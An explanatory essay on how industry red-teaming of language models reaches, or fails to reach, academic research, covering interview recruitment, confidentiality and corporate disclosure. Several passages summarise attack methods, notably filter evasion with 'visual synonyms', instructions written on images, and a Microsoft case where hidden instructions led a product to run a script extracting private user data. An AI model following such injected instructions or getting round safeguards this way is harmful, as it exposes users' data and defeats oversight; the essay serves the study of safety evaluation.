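# Why industry red-teamers are under-represented in academic research on language-model safety evaluation, and what the gap costs

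## Who red-teams language models and how their work becomes research

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail or produce harmful output, in order to find its weaknesses. The systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write a reply to whatever a person types (the prompt). The term goes back to war games. The Prussian army of the early nineteenth century used red pieces for the enemy, and American planners in the Cold War had a red team play the Soviet Union. The term then passed into cybersecurity as a name for staged attacks on computer systems, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

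Language-model red-teaming falls roughly into two kinds, which NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* sets out. Security red-teamers look for ways to steal data from a model or break into the software around it. Content red-teamers try to get the model to write something it should not, such as instructions for a crime, a bigoted remark or a promise its owner never authorised.

### From a prompt to a fix

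A red team begins with a threat model, which describes the system, who will use it, what could go wrong and who would be harmed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of a general chatbot that knows some law. Its users have no legal training, and the chatbot might give one of them false legal advice. If that person relies on the advice in court, they could be fined.

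A tester playing such a user might type that a landlord has kept a deposit and ask which statute to cite. If the chatbot confidently makes up a statute, a judge, human or automatic, compares the reply with the threat model and records a failure. The developer then changes the system so that it declines to give legal advice and points to reputable sources, the defences CSET proposes. The tester sends the question again, with some rewordings, to check whether the fix works.

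One bad reply is weak evidence of how often a chatbot invents statutes. This mostly doesn't bother red-teamers, because they want to learn what a model can do, and as NVIDIA points out, a single occurrence shows that a failure is possible.

Real cases follow much the same course. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of the image generator DALL-E got sexual pictures past its filters with "visual synonyms", requests for something that merely looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. The company asks its testers to record each finding in a set format, with the prompt and reply, the type of harm, a risk level, and notes on how they chose that level. Companies build their later tests from these records. NVIDIA likewise stores attacks that have worked once and tries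 them on other models with garak, a free tool that covers more than 120 kinds of weakness.

### The people and what they can see

Company staff see more of a model and its use than other red-teamers do. Some belong to dedicated red teams, while others, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, work in a legal department, a trust-and-safety division or a product group. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, and its staff can test any of them. One is usually a "helpful-only" version, which answers every request, including harmful ones, and so reveals what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Staff can also base tests on what customers type. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of test conversations modelled on difficult cases from the company's own user traffic, chosen because existing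 models did not yet handle them well. Outside researchers cannot build that test because they do not have access to the traffic.

A second group works under contract through data vendors, firms that supply people by the task to label data or rate a model's answers. In the early development of its chatbot, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained workers this way and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Gillespie and colleagues note that the same workers also judged whether the replies were harmful. Anthropic still uses workers from data platforms for adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1. Ahmad and colleagues explain that a labelling interface directs testers to specific tasks and produces tidy data, whereas an ordinary chat window leaves them room to explore.

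Companies also bring in outside experts for particular models or risks. For GPT-4, OpenAI enlisted more than fifty, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, and it later set up a standing network it can call on. Specialist firms do similar work for a fee. One of them, Trajectory Labs, tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, sending more than 6,500 requests.

The company decides which version of the model these outsiders attack, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs. Testing a model without safeguards can reveal its raw capability early enough to influence training, but that model behaves differently from the product the public will use. Versions with some or all of the safeguards behave more like the product. Testers can examine the whole system, including account monitoring, only after release, when the public is already using it.

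The choice of version can change the results considerably. When Anthropic sent clearly harmful requests to Claude Fable 5.1 through its programming interface, with no standing instructions, 94.67 percent of the replies were harmless. On the company's consumer website, where standing instructions precede every conversation, the figure was 99.53 percent. The underlying model was the same, but harmful replies were about eleven times as common through the programming interface.

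Independent evaluators are either organisations whose main business is assessing models, such as METR and Apollo Research, or government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), before GPT-5's release such groups received early versions of the model, selected internal results, copies with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In return, the evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI keeps the term "red teaming" for stress tests of particular safeguards and lists these assessments separately, though much of the work would count as red teaming under the broader definition. In embedded assessment, a closer arrangement, evaluators work temporarily inside the company under agreed terms, with access to its internal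 systems.

Most academics and hobbyists have the same access as any customer, through a chat window or a programming interface that charges by use. They can study a model's internals only if its developer has made the model available for download. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited outside safety researchers to apply to test models before release, but such access is an exception that a company grants. Over 2,000 volunteers attacked the leading models at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, and when NVIDIA researchers and their university colleagues interviewed practitioners for a study of red-teaming, some were artists. The groups also overlap, since some of the DEF CON volunteers red-teamed for companies in their working hours.

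### Datasets, success rates and system cards

Much academic work on red teaming tests models with datasets of prompts or conversations written to provoke harmful output. Researchers can run a dataset against any model they can access and compare the results with those of earlier papers. The people who compile a dataset also decide what the test counts as harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four widely used datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, harm is whatever human raters judged harmful when they compared pairs of replies. In AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial strings from 2023, it is a breach of the model's own safety constraints. In HarmBench, it is anything that falls under a fixed list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. Because these definitions differ, a model could do well on one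 dataset and badly on another.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a team that tries two jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's refusals) on the same system and obtains a rate of 0.65 with its own and 0.40 with an older one. The new jailbreak did better on those attempts, under that judge, but whether it is better in general depends on choices that can't be read from the two rates.

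A jailbreak's measured success rate depends partly on how many times the tester tries each prompt. A jailbreak that works one time in ten has a success rate of 10 percent if each prompt gets a single attempt. If the tester makes ten independent attempts at each prompt and counts the prompt as broken when any of them works, the rate is about 65 percent, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The rate also depends on the mix of prompts. An automated attacker from the firm Gray Swan got useful information out of Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 of 200 queries, or 1 percent. Half of the queries were plainly harmful and half were "dual-use", meaning that an honest person might have good reason to ask them. Both successes were on dual-use queries, so the rate was 2 percent for those and 0 percent for the plainly harmful ones.

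A judge decides whether an attack has succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple program that searches for telltale phrases, or another language model, and all three struggle with borderline cases. Two practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues could not easily say whether a model that supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has broken copyright, and so whether the attack had worked.

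A single-turn test sends one prompt and scores one reply. A multi-turn test runs over several exchanges, so the attacker can start innocently, watch how the model responds and change course. Anthropic describes a conversation in which a user kept rewording a request for a list of invented political supporters. The model declined each time, but while declining it explained how someone could put such a list together. A single-turn test would have recorded only the first refusal. Fixed datasets suit single-turn testing because prompts written in advance cannot be adapted to the model's answers, a limitation that CSET raises about benchmark-style tools in general. OpenAI uses automated attackers that adapt as they go for its multi-turn tests, and it counts the model as successful only if it resists every attack in a given budget.

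Companies report such results in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its testing, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. According to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the figures in these documents instead of running their own tests.

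Testing by a model's developer is first-party evaluation, and testing by an outside body is third-party evaluation. A single document can contain both. When a developer publishes results for its own model and a rival's, Reuel and colleagues class the results for its own model as first-party and those for the rival's as third-party. The tester and the publisher can also be different organizations. Gray Swan, an outside firm, tested Claude, but Anthropic described the test in its own words in its card.

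### Two routes into research

Red-teamers' knowledge can reach the research literature in two ways. The first is publication, in which practitioners or their employers release a dataset, paper, tool or system card that others build on. This includes less formal sharing, such as swapping techniques on social media. One of the researchers in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study made a dataset from an online forum where users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. Gray Swan picked 1,804 attacks from entries to its public competitions and turned them into a benchmark that several developers now use.

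The second route is to answer researchers' questions. *Organization Matters* (2025), for example, draws on interviews with 17 people in China, including red-teamers inside technology companies, outsourced workers, product managers and university researchers. Interviews can reveal judgments that a dataset doesn't record. A reader can count how many prompts in a dataset concern illegal acts and how many concern false stories about celebrities, but would have to ask the compiler to learn that they thought the celebrity stories less severe. There may also be few other ways to study red-teaming in industry, because companies do it in confidential settings that academics can rarely observe. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing interviews.

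The second route is open to people who have published nothing, but only if researchers find them. That depends on the sampling frame, the list from which researchers pick the people they invite. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues built theirs from publications. They searched for "red teaming" on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, and on Papers with Code, which paired papers with their software, and took a hundred results from each. After removing duplicates and work on other subjects, they had 107 candidates, each with a name, e-mail address and affiliation. They ranked these people by how often others had downloaded, starred or cited their work, and sent invitations from the top down.

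Recruiting this way is reasonable for a study of how people make red-teaming datasets. However, a red-teamer with no public dataset or paper could not receive an invitation. Researchers can count non-response, where an invited person refuses or never answers, and can sometimes reduce it with a reminder or a better offer, but these don't reach people who were never invited.

The effect can be large even if everyone invited accepts. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 red-teamers, half in companies and half in universities, and that one in ten of those in companies has published something, compared with eight in ten of the academics. The sampling frame then holds 50 people from companies and 400 from universities, so industry makes up half of the profession but 11 percent of the frame. Ranking by downloads and citations could reduce industry's share of the invitations further if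 company work attracts less academic attention, or increase it if the few datasets companies release become standard.

Publication affects what interviews cover as well as who is interviewed. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read each participant's released papers and datasets beforehand and built their questions around them, to keep participants from giving an idealised account from memory. This is good interviewing practice, but it steers the discussion towards work that is already public.

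Researchers can also find red-teamers to interview through employers, at professional meetings, or by asking each practitioner to introduce another. This lets them approach people who haven't published, although an NDA or an employer's review of interviews may still prevent some from answering.

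## Interview studies: who was asked, who agreed and who refused

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 of the 107 people on their list, and 22 agreed to an interview. Sixteen of those invited were in industry, and three of them agreed.

| Stage | Industry | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets and repositories on the list | 19 | 107 | 18% |
| Invitations sent | 16 | 76 | 21% |
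| Interviews held | 3 | 22 | 14% |

Industry's share rose slightly between the list and the invitations, so inviting people in order of rank did not reduce it. The share fell when people replied, because 19 percent of industry invitees accepted (3 of 16), compared with 32 percent of everyone else (19 of 60). At the higher rate, about five people from industry would have taken part.

With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37, meaning that if industry invitees were exactly as willing as the rest, a split at least this unusual would still occur about 37 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size, researchers would need to invite about 175 people from each group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the industry acceptance rate is about 4 to 46 percent, so industry red-teamers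 might be far less willing than academics, or slightly more willing.

The paper does not explain why the 54 people did not take part, or separate those who refused from those who never answered. The thirteen in industry may have had legal worries, lacked time, or not seen the e-mail.

Most of the people who accepted were early in their academic careers. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and the others included a postdoctoral researcher, an undergraduate and a high-school student. All had a background in computer science.

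### People who were never on the list

If industry red-teamers really were less willing to take part, the study lost about two industry interviews as a result. It may have lost more because its list included only people with a public dataset or paper, and nobody has counted the industry red-teamers who have neither.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that half of all red-teamers work in industry and that the list had reflected this. Industry would then have received 38 of the 76 invitations. At the acceptance rates above, about 7 people from industry and 12 others would have agreed, making industry's share of the interviews 37 percent. If the researchers had instead kept their list and industry invitees had accepted as often as everyone else, that share would have been only 21 percent.

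The figure of one half is a guess. The calculation also assumes that red-teamers who have published nothing would agree to an interview as readily as those who have published. This seems doubtful, because someone whose employer has already allowed a dataset to be published has at least one subject they can safely discuss.

Thirty-four of the 107 projects were collaborations between universities and companies, and another 19 came from industry alone, so about half of the list had some company involvement. The researchers recorded one main contact per project, and since so few invitations went to industry, most contacts for the joint projects were probably academics. Writing to their company co-authors as well would have widened the search with little effort, although it would still have reached only people who publish.

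### Reasons for refusing

Most of the recorded reasons for refusing interviews come from people in jobs related to red-teaming. The closest are practitioners who check language models for representational harms, meaning output that stereotypes, demeans or ignores a social group. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), which draws on interviews with 12 of these practitioners, reports that people in relevant roles often declined because of NDAs or other confidentiality concerns. Some of the 12 left questions unanswered for the same reason, so the number of participants can overstate how much information a study obtained from industry.

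Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) give a later and fuller account of the same interviews in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. They report sending cold e-mails to 73 practitioners found through LinkedIn, company websites and conference papers. One of the 73 gave an interview. The other eleven participants came through the researchers' professional networks, social media and referrals.

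A response rate of one in 73, or 1.4 percent, weakens the case for blaming the list. If unpublished red-teamers responded to strangers at that rate, 38 invitations would produce an average of about 0.5 interviews. A better list would then help only if the researchers also found a better way to approach the people on it.

Other researchers have met similar refusals. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff at technology companies. Many people declined to be interviewed, citing NDAs, privacy, or advice from company lawyers about intellectual property. Others gave no reason. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners but had a high drop-out rate, which it tentatively attributes to the sensitivity of the subject.

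Sometimes a company refuses on behalf of all its staff. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked two large multinationals to let them interview practitioners about attacks on machine-learning systems. Both companies carried out internal risk assessments and declined. The researchers turned to start-ups, where they could put their case directly to the people in charge, and interviewed 15 people at firms with fewer than 200 employees. The sample therefore included no large companies. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, so the study is weak evidence of what the same companies would do now.

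*In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) is the most detailed account of the problem. It looks back on three studies with 86 technology workers, many of them in computer vision. Some people agreed to an interview and then withdrew over legal concerns when their company was in the middle of a new controversy. Others distrusted academics, whom they expected to behave like journalists in search of a damaging headline. One woman, who had left her company over ethical concerns and had never spoken about her time there, told Scheuerman, "The NDA is really the fear."

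People who are busy or don't want to talk can also use an NDA as a polite excuse, so the reasons people give for declining may exaggerate its importance. Scheuerman's evidence is better on this point because many of the people who expressed worry about their NDAs did so during interviews, when they didn't need an excuse. This suggests that the fear is real, though it can't show how many refusals the fear explains.

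Some of the researchers turned away by the two multinationals got a rather different response to an anonymous survey. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues collected questionnaires from 139 practitioners. Only one person cited confidentiality as the reason for not taking part, while nine others said they knew too little about the subject or did not find it relevant. People who ignored the request gave no reason, so the true number with confidentiality worries is surely higher. Still, the participants answered questions about attacks on their own systems, a sensitive topic, without being paid. Anonymity may remove much of the difficulty of recruiting them. But a questionnaire gives researchers little chance to ask follow-up questions, which is much of the reason for interviewing red-teamers.

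### Studies that reached company staff

Some researchers have interviewed a fair number of industry red-teamers. In *Organization Matters*, ten of the 17 participants worked for technology companies, eight in-house and two at firms that red-team on contract. Five others were university researchers and two had links to government. (The role counts in the paper's text add up to only 15, apparently because they omit the first two interviewees, with whom the researchers tested their questions. The paper's table lists all 17.) Industry's share was 59 percent, about four times its share in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues.

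The recruitment method probably explains part of the difference. The researchers, all at Syracuse University in the United States, looked for people in China through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and asked participants to suggest others. People qualified if they did red-teaming or closely related work on generative AI that concerned harm to users, and they didn't need a public dataset.

This method favoured young people with little red-teaming experience. The participants were between 19 and 35 years old, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Their fields included e-commerce, fashion and psychological therapy. Junior staff at such companies can describe their daily work well, but they may know little about how management uses their findings. They also do not represent the red teams of the largest American developers. The account of recruitment does not include the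 number of refusals, so the study's success in reaching industry does not show that most people it approached were willing to take part.

Interviewing more company staff affected what the researchers heard. One participant at a social media platform described a team of four who divided up a list of keywords and discussed only the words assigned to them. A university researcher talked instead about writing adaptable ethical principles into a model. A study with three industry participants could easily miss the use of keyword lists.

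For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski contacted the people who were most active in online discussions of how to make language models misbehave, and asked each interviewee to suggest others. They did this in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The 28 participants included people from Microsoft, Google, the data vendor Scale AI, several universities and a cannabis farm.

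These employers make the sample look closer to industry red-teaming than it was. An engineer at Google who tricks a chatbot in the evening is not red-teaming for Google, and Inie and colleagues note that formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. The early date may also have made recruitment easier, because companies had had only weeks to decide what their staff could say about red-teaming. The same people might be harder to recruit today.

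Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, worked around the problem of secrecy by giving practitioners a red-teaming task. They recruited 11 people who currently evaluate and red-team generative AI in industry. For about an hour, each participant attacked a model with prompts and tools that the researchers supplied, thinking aloud, and then answered questions about the experience. Participants could show how they worked without revealing anything about an employer's models. They still revealed some things about their ordinary practice. For instance, three wanted the tool to draw on real cases from incidents that internal teams had collected.

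Researchers who watch someone use a new tool for an hour can learn how that person rewrites a prompt, but not which findings their company acts on or who makes those decisions. Still, the design seems promising as a way to include people who would refuse a conventional interview.

### Personal contacts and company researchers

Deng and colleagues came from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, and the first author worked on the study as an Apple intern. This fits an earlier observation by Bieringer and colleagues that corporate research groups carry out many of the studies of industry practitioners because companies are wary of outsiders. Researchers inside a company may therefore get better access.

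Evidence is mixed on whether a company affiliation helps researchers recruit industry participants. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, whose two lead authors were an IBM researcher and an IBM intern, invited 16 people from industry, and three accepted. Harvey and colleagues ran their study through Microsoft Research and got one interview from 73 cold e-mails. The team with no company affiliation, at Syracuse, had ten participants from technology companies. A well-known company's name does not seem to make strangers more likely to agree, and it may put off people who work for a competitor.

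Scheuerman found that introductions from people inside companies worked best. Posting on Twitter and asking colleagues to post on Blind, an anonymous forum for technology workers, met with mostly scepticism. In one project, a company e-mail address also made potential participants more trusting. Even so, many people did not reply to an introduction from a mutual acquaintance. Building these relationships took a couple of years, and recruiting for a single study took about another year.

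Cold approaches can still work for some groups. For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), researchers contacted more than 150 AI developers in Europe through LinkedIn to ask about privacy risks. Most never got as far as exchanging e-mails, but of the 45 who did, 17 (38 percent) gave interviews. The researchers found eight more participants through personal contacts and referrals.

The table compares the approaches for which researchers reported both how many people they contacted and how many took part.

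| Study | People approached | Number approached | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Red-teamers who were not men | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Creators and users of red-teaming datasets outside industry | 60 | 19 (32%) |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Creators and users of red-teaming datasets in industry | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| *We are not Future-ready* | AI developers in Europe, through LinkedIn | Over 150 | 17 (at most 11%) |
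| Harvey and colleagues | Practitioners who might measure representational harms, by cold e-mail | 73 | 1 (1.4%) |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare. Both teams interviewed people between June and August 2024, and both wrote to people they did not know. The team that offered a $75 gift card did far worse than the team that paid nothing, so money is unlikely to explain the gap. The subject might explain it, since asking a developer about privacy is less delicate than asking an evaluator how a company's product demeans people. But the countries, employers and means of contact also differed, and two studies are not enough to separate these causes.

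Recruiting through contacts can narrow a sample, because researchers' friends, and the friends they recommend, are likely to share employers and opinions. *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs, recruited through 47 personal invitations and posts on two online boards for people interested in responsible technology. Its sample was small, and many of the interviewees already cared about ethics or participation. The researchers would have liked to interview several people from different teams at the largest companies, because one interview reveals little about the culture of a whole company.

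Recruiting through networks also misses some groups almost entirely. Scheuerman found that contract workers were invisible to outside researchers because most cannot disclose which companies they work for. One way round this was to hire data labellers for interviews through a freelancing site. Researchers could try the same with contract workers who red-team through data vendors.

### Anonymity in a small profession

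A promise of anonymity protects an interviewee less when few people do the same job. A company might employ 40 red-teamers, including ten women, only one of whom used to be a lawyer. A paper that quotes "a former lawyer on the red team of a large AI company" and calls her "she" would identify her to all of her colleagues, including her manager, the person she would worry about most.

Researchers deal with this by removing detail. Inie and colleagues list their participants' job titles and employers separately so that readers cannot match them. Harvey and colleagues deleted their recordings once they had transcripts without names, and let participants check any direct quotes before publication. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) leaves out demographic details and describes companies and roles only in general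 terms. The researchers had promised potential participants this kind of protection but still expected that confidentiality worries had affected who came forward.

Studies vary a good deal in how much they reveal about participants. The table in *Organization Matters* lists each person's gender, age, role, team size and field on a single line, and only two of the 17 were women. A close colleague could probably recognise some of the participants, and a cautious red-teamer who saw the table might decline to join the next study.

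Stricter anonymity makes the results harder to use. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list each participant's location, background and expertise but not their employer. Readers cannot tell which three participants came from industry, so they cannot compare the industry and academic participants' answers, even informally.

Researchers can name former employees more easily than current ones. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study of people who decide what may appear on online platforms, most participants from industry chose to remain anonymous. Of the 16 participants who agreed to be named, seven reported industry experience, and six of those seven had left major technology companies. Former employees can be franker, but their knowledge dates quickly, which is a serious drawback in red-teaming, where the models and the attacks change within months.

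### What interviews can establish

A few interviews can show that a practice exists. If one red-teamer credibly describes working from a fixed list of keywords, then at least one company works that way. To learn how many companies do, researchers would need a representative sample of the profession, which none of these studies has. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can identify the problems practitioners face with public tests but cannot show how common those problems are.

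Interviewers usually stop at saturation, the point at which new interviews bring up nothing new. Bieringer and colleagues heard no new topics after eight interviews and stopped at 15. Saturation is a reasonable rule for deciding when to stop interviewing one kind of person. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also stopped at saturation, but most of their participants were PhD students. Reaching it implies that a few more PhD students would have added little, but a few more people from industry might still have raised something new.

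It is also hard to tell which way the missing people would have changed the results. Harvey and colleagues suspect that their sample leans towards practitioners who had trouble with public tests, because they had something to complain about. Red-teamers who agree to talk might be unusually critical of their employers, or they might equally work for the most relaxed companies and give too favourable an impression of the rest, and a single study could include both kinds.

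Researchers could settle some of this with little extra work by reporting, for each type of employer, how many people they approached and how, how many never answered, and what reasons others gave for refusing. They could also randomly offer half of the invitees an interview and the other half an anonymous questionnaire. If many more people from industry accepted the questionnaire than the interview, while academics accepted both about equally, fear of being identified would be a likely explanation. If industry red-teamers ignored both, researchers would have more reason to look at workload, lack of interest or a general ban by employers.

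## What companies publish about red teaming and what they leave out

If companies published most of what their red teams learned, the shortage of interviews would matter less. How much they publish depends on what one counts.

Companies contributed to about half of the datasets and code repositories on the list that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compiled to find interviewees, which suggests that the industry publishes a fair amount. But a dataset of fifty prompts counts as much on that list as one of fifty thousand, and a search for datasets is unlikely to find a system card.

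### Counting papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a much larger count, though of safety research in general. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then an OpenAI language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

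The companies wrote about a third of the safety papers, compared with 27 percent of all the papers. Safety papers made up 15 percent of their output, compared with 12 percent at the universities. Many papers have authors from several institutions, and when Strauss and colleagues divided the credit by number of authors, the companies' share of the safety papers rose to 37 percent.

The ratio of two academic papers for every corporate one depends partly on which institutions were chosen. Adding a seventh university would have raised the academic total, and adding Amazon or NVIDIA would have raised the corporate one. The count is also not adjusted for how many researchers each institution employs, so it cannot show whether a typical company researcher publishes less than a typical academic.

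Other researchers use what companies publish. The corporate papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, and the academic papers averaged 22. The true corporate average is probably higher, because the data are missing about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper.

The companies behind these averages differ widely. Google DeepMind produced 63 percent of the corporate papers on generative AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic together produced 8 percent, when credit for each paper is divided among its authors. Google DeepMind's output also fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and that its move from pure research towards product work probably contributed.

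Nobody can tell from this count how many papers were about red teaming, because Strauss and colleagues sorted the safety papers into eight categories, none of them red teaming, and allowed each paper only one. A paper about a new jailbreak could have ended up under "testing and evaluation" or "privacy and security", depending on how its abstract described the work.

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in the dataset on moderation and filtering, the checks companies place around a model to catch harmful requests and replies. Company red teams often attack products with those checks in place, so an academic who read only the published papers would learn much more about models than about the products that contain them.

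Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, so a 200-page card adds nothing to their total, although a short research post on Anthropic's website adds one. Companies that publish few papers may publish many cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine companies up to September 2026. Nine of the models are OpenAI's and seven are Anthropic's, so the two companies account for 57 percent of the cards but only 8 percent of the corporate papers.

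The comparison is loose because the two sources cover different years and companies, and a trading-card set doesn't have to include every model. Still, it suggests that counting papers seriously understates what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose.

### Scoring disclosures

Transparency indices avoid some of these problems because they measure whether a particular fact is public, wherever it appears. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

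The fall is partly due to changes in the indicators and the companies scored. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But part of the fall is due to a few companies no longer disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

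None of the 100 indicators is specifically about red teaming. On the closest ones, companies earn points for publishing risk evaluations when they release a model, naming the outside bodies that tested it, and releasing the code and prompts others would need to repeat the tests. A company could earn the point for risk evaluations by publishing results from standard benchmarks, without doing any red teaming.

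Even so, Wan and colleagues' findings on evaluation are useful. They found that in 2025 companies tended to disclose that they had tested for risks, and often reported the results, but many gave too little detail for an outsider to reproduce the work. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 among the models in the index, so the scores do not cover cards published in 2026.

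Reuel and colleagues measured detail more directly. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties, from 0 to 3 on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. A vague mention scored 1, a concrete result with little explanation of the method scored 2, and an account with enough detail to interpret properly scored 3. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

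The size of this gap partly reflects how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party work by subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers, which describe their methods at length. They compared these with the documents developers write to introduce a model, many of which skip several of the subjects entirely. When academic developers released their own models, their reports at release averaged 0.77, not much higher than the 0.56 for companies.

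Reuel and colleagues scored developers' reporting on seven subjects, which do not include red teaming. The closest is sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violence, and developers reported on it more consistently than on any other subject. Google averaged 2.0 on it, Anthropic 1.33 and OpenAI 1.29, so a typical report from Anthropic or OpenAI fell between a vague mention and a bare result.

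The researchers also left out joint reports with bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, because these mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. That was sensible for a study of social impact, but it meant the study omitted some of the testing that most resembles expert red-teaming.

### Conclusions, methods, tools and data

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which the company set up in 2018. In one case study, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused when testers typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when they wrote the same kind of instruction on top of an image.

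Microsoft could publish four different things about this test:

- The conclusion is that the model's safeguards were weaker for images than for text.
- The method is to write the instruction on an image.
- The tool is any software that helps a tester do this many times.
- The data are the images and requests the testers tried, the model's replies, and the testers' verdict on each reply.

Outsiders who have only a company's conclusion have to take it on trust. If they also know the method, they can try the attack on another model, and a good tool makes that quicker. But they would need the data to tell whether "usually refused" meant 60 percent of the time or 95 percent, or whether another judge would have called the same replies harmful.

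Bullwinkel and colleagues share much about their conclusions and methods. They give eight general lessons, including that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. They also explain the team's scheme for describing any attack, which covers the system under test, the person the tester is imitating, the techniques, the weakness that let the attack succeed, and the harm that could follow. The tester may imitate an ordinary user as well as a malicious one, since ordinary users can also cause failures by accident.

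Some of the examples Bullwinkel and colleagues give are quite specific. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the product would read, got it to write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A security researcher could learn a good deal from this sequence, even though the paper does not name the product.

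By October 2024 Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The paper contains five case studies, so readers get a close look at no more than about 6 percent of the operations. The team chose the cases to illustrate its lessons, which is reasonable in a paper of this kind, but nobody can use them to estimate how often Microsoft's products fail or which failures are most common.

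OpenAI's paper on external red teaming, by Ahmad and colleagues, is also mainly about method. The company has worked with outside testers since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. Published methods of this sort can influence work well outside research. A 2023 American executive order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red teaming, and Ahmad and colleagues note that it drew partly on the practices of companies such as OpenAI.

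Companies have also released their tools. Microsoft gives away PyRIT, which its own red team uses to automate attacks. According to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026), the company has since added RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT and tests AI agents (systems that take actions such as reading e-mail or running code). NVIDIA's garak is another free tool.

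A company that releases a red-teaming tool shares some of what its red team knows through the choice of attacks built into it. The tool also lets a university with little money run tests that would otherwise take months to program. But it doesn't include a record of what happened when the company used it on its own products. A researcher who downloads PyRIT can attack a Microsoft chatbot but still won't know which attacks Microsoft's team tried first, or which vulnerabilities it decided were not worth fixing.

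### From Anthropic's 2022 release to later datasets

Companies have sometimes released the data too. In 2022, Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* together with 38,961 conversations in which 324 crowd workers had attacked its models. The workers rated their success after each conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, and Anthropic included the failed attacks as well as the successful ones. Other researchers could therefore read whole attacks, disagree with the workers' ratings, or study what people tried in the attacks that failed.

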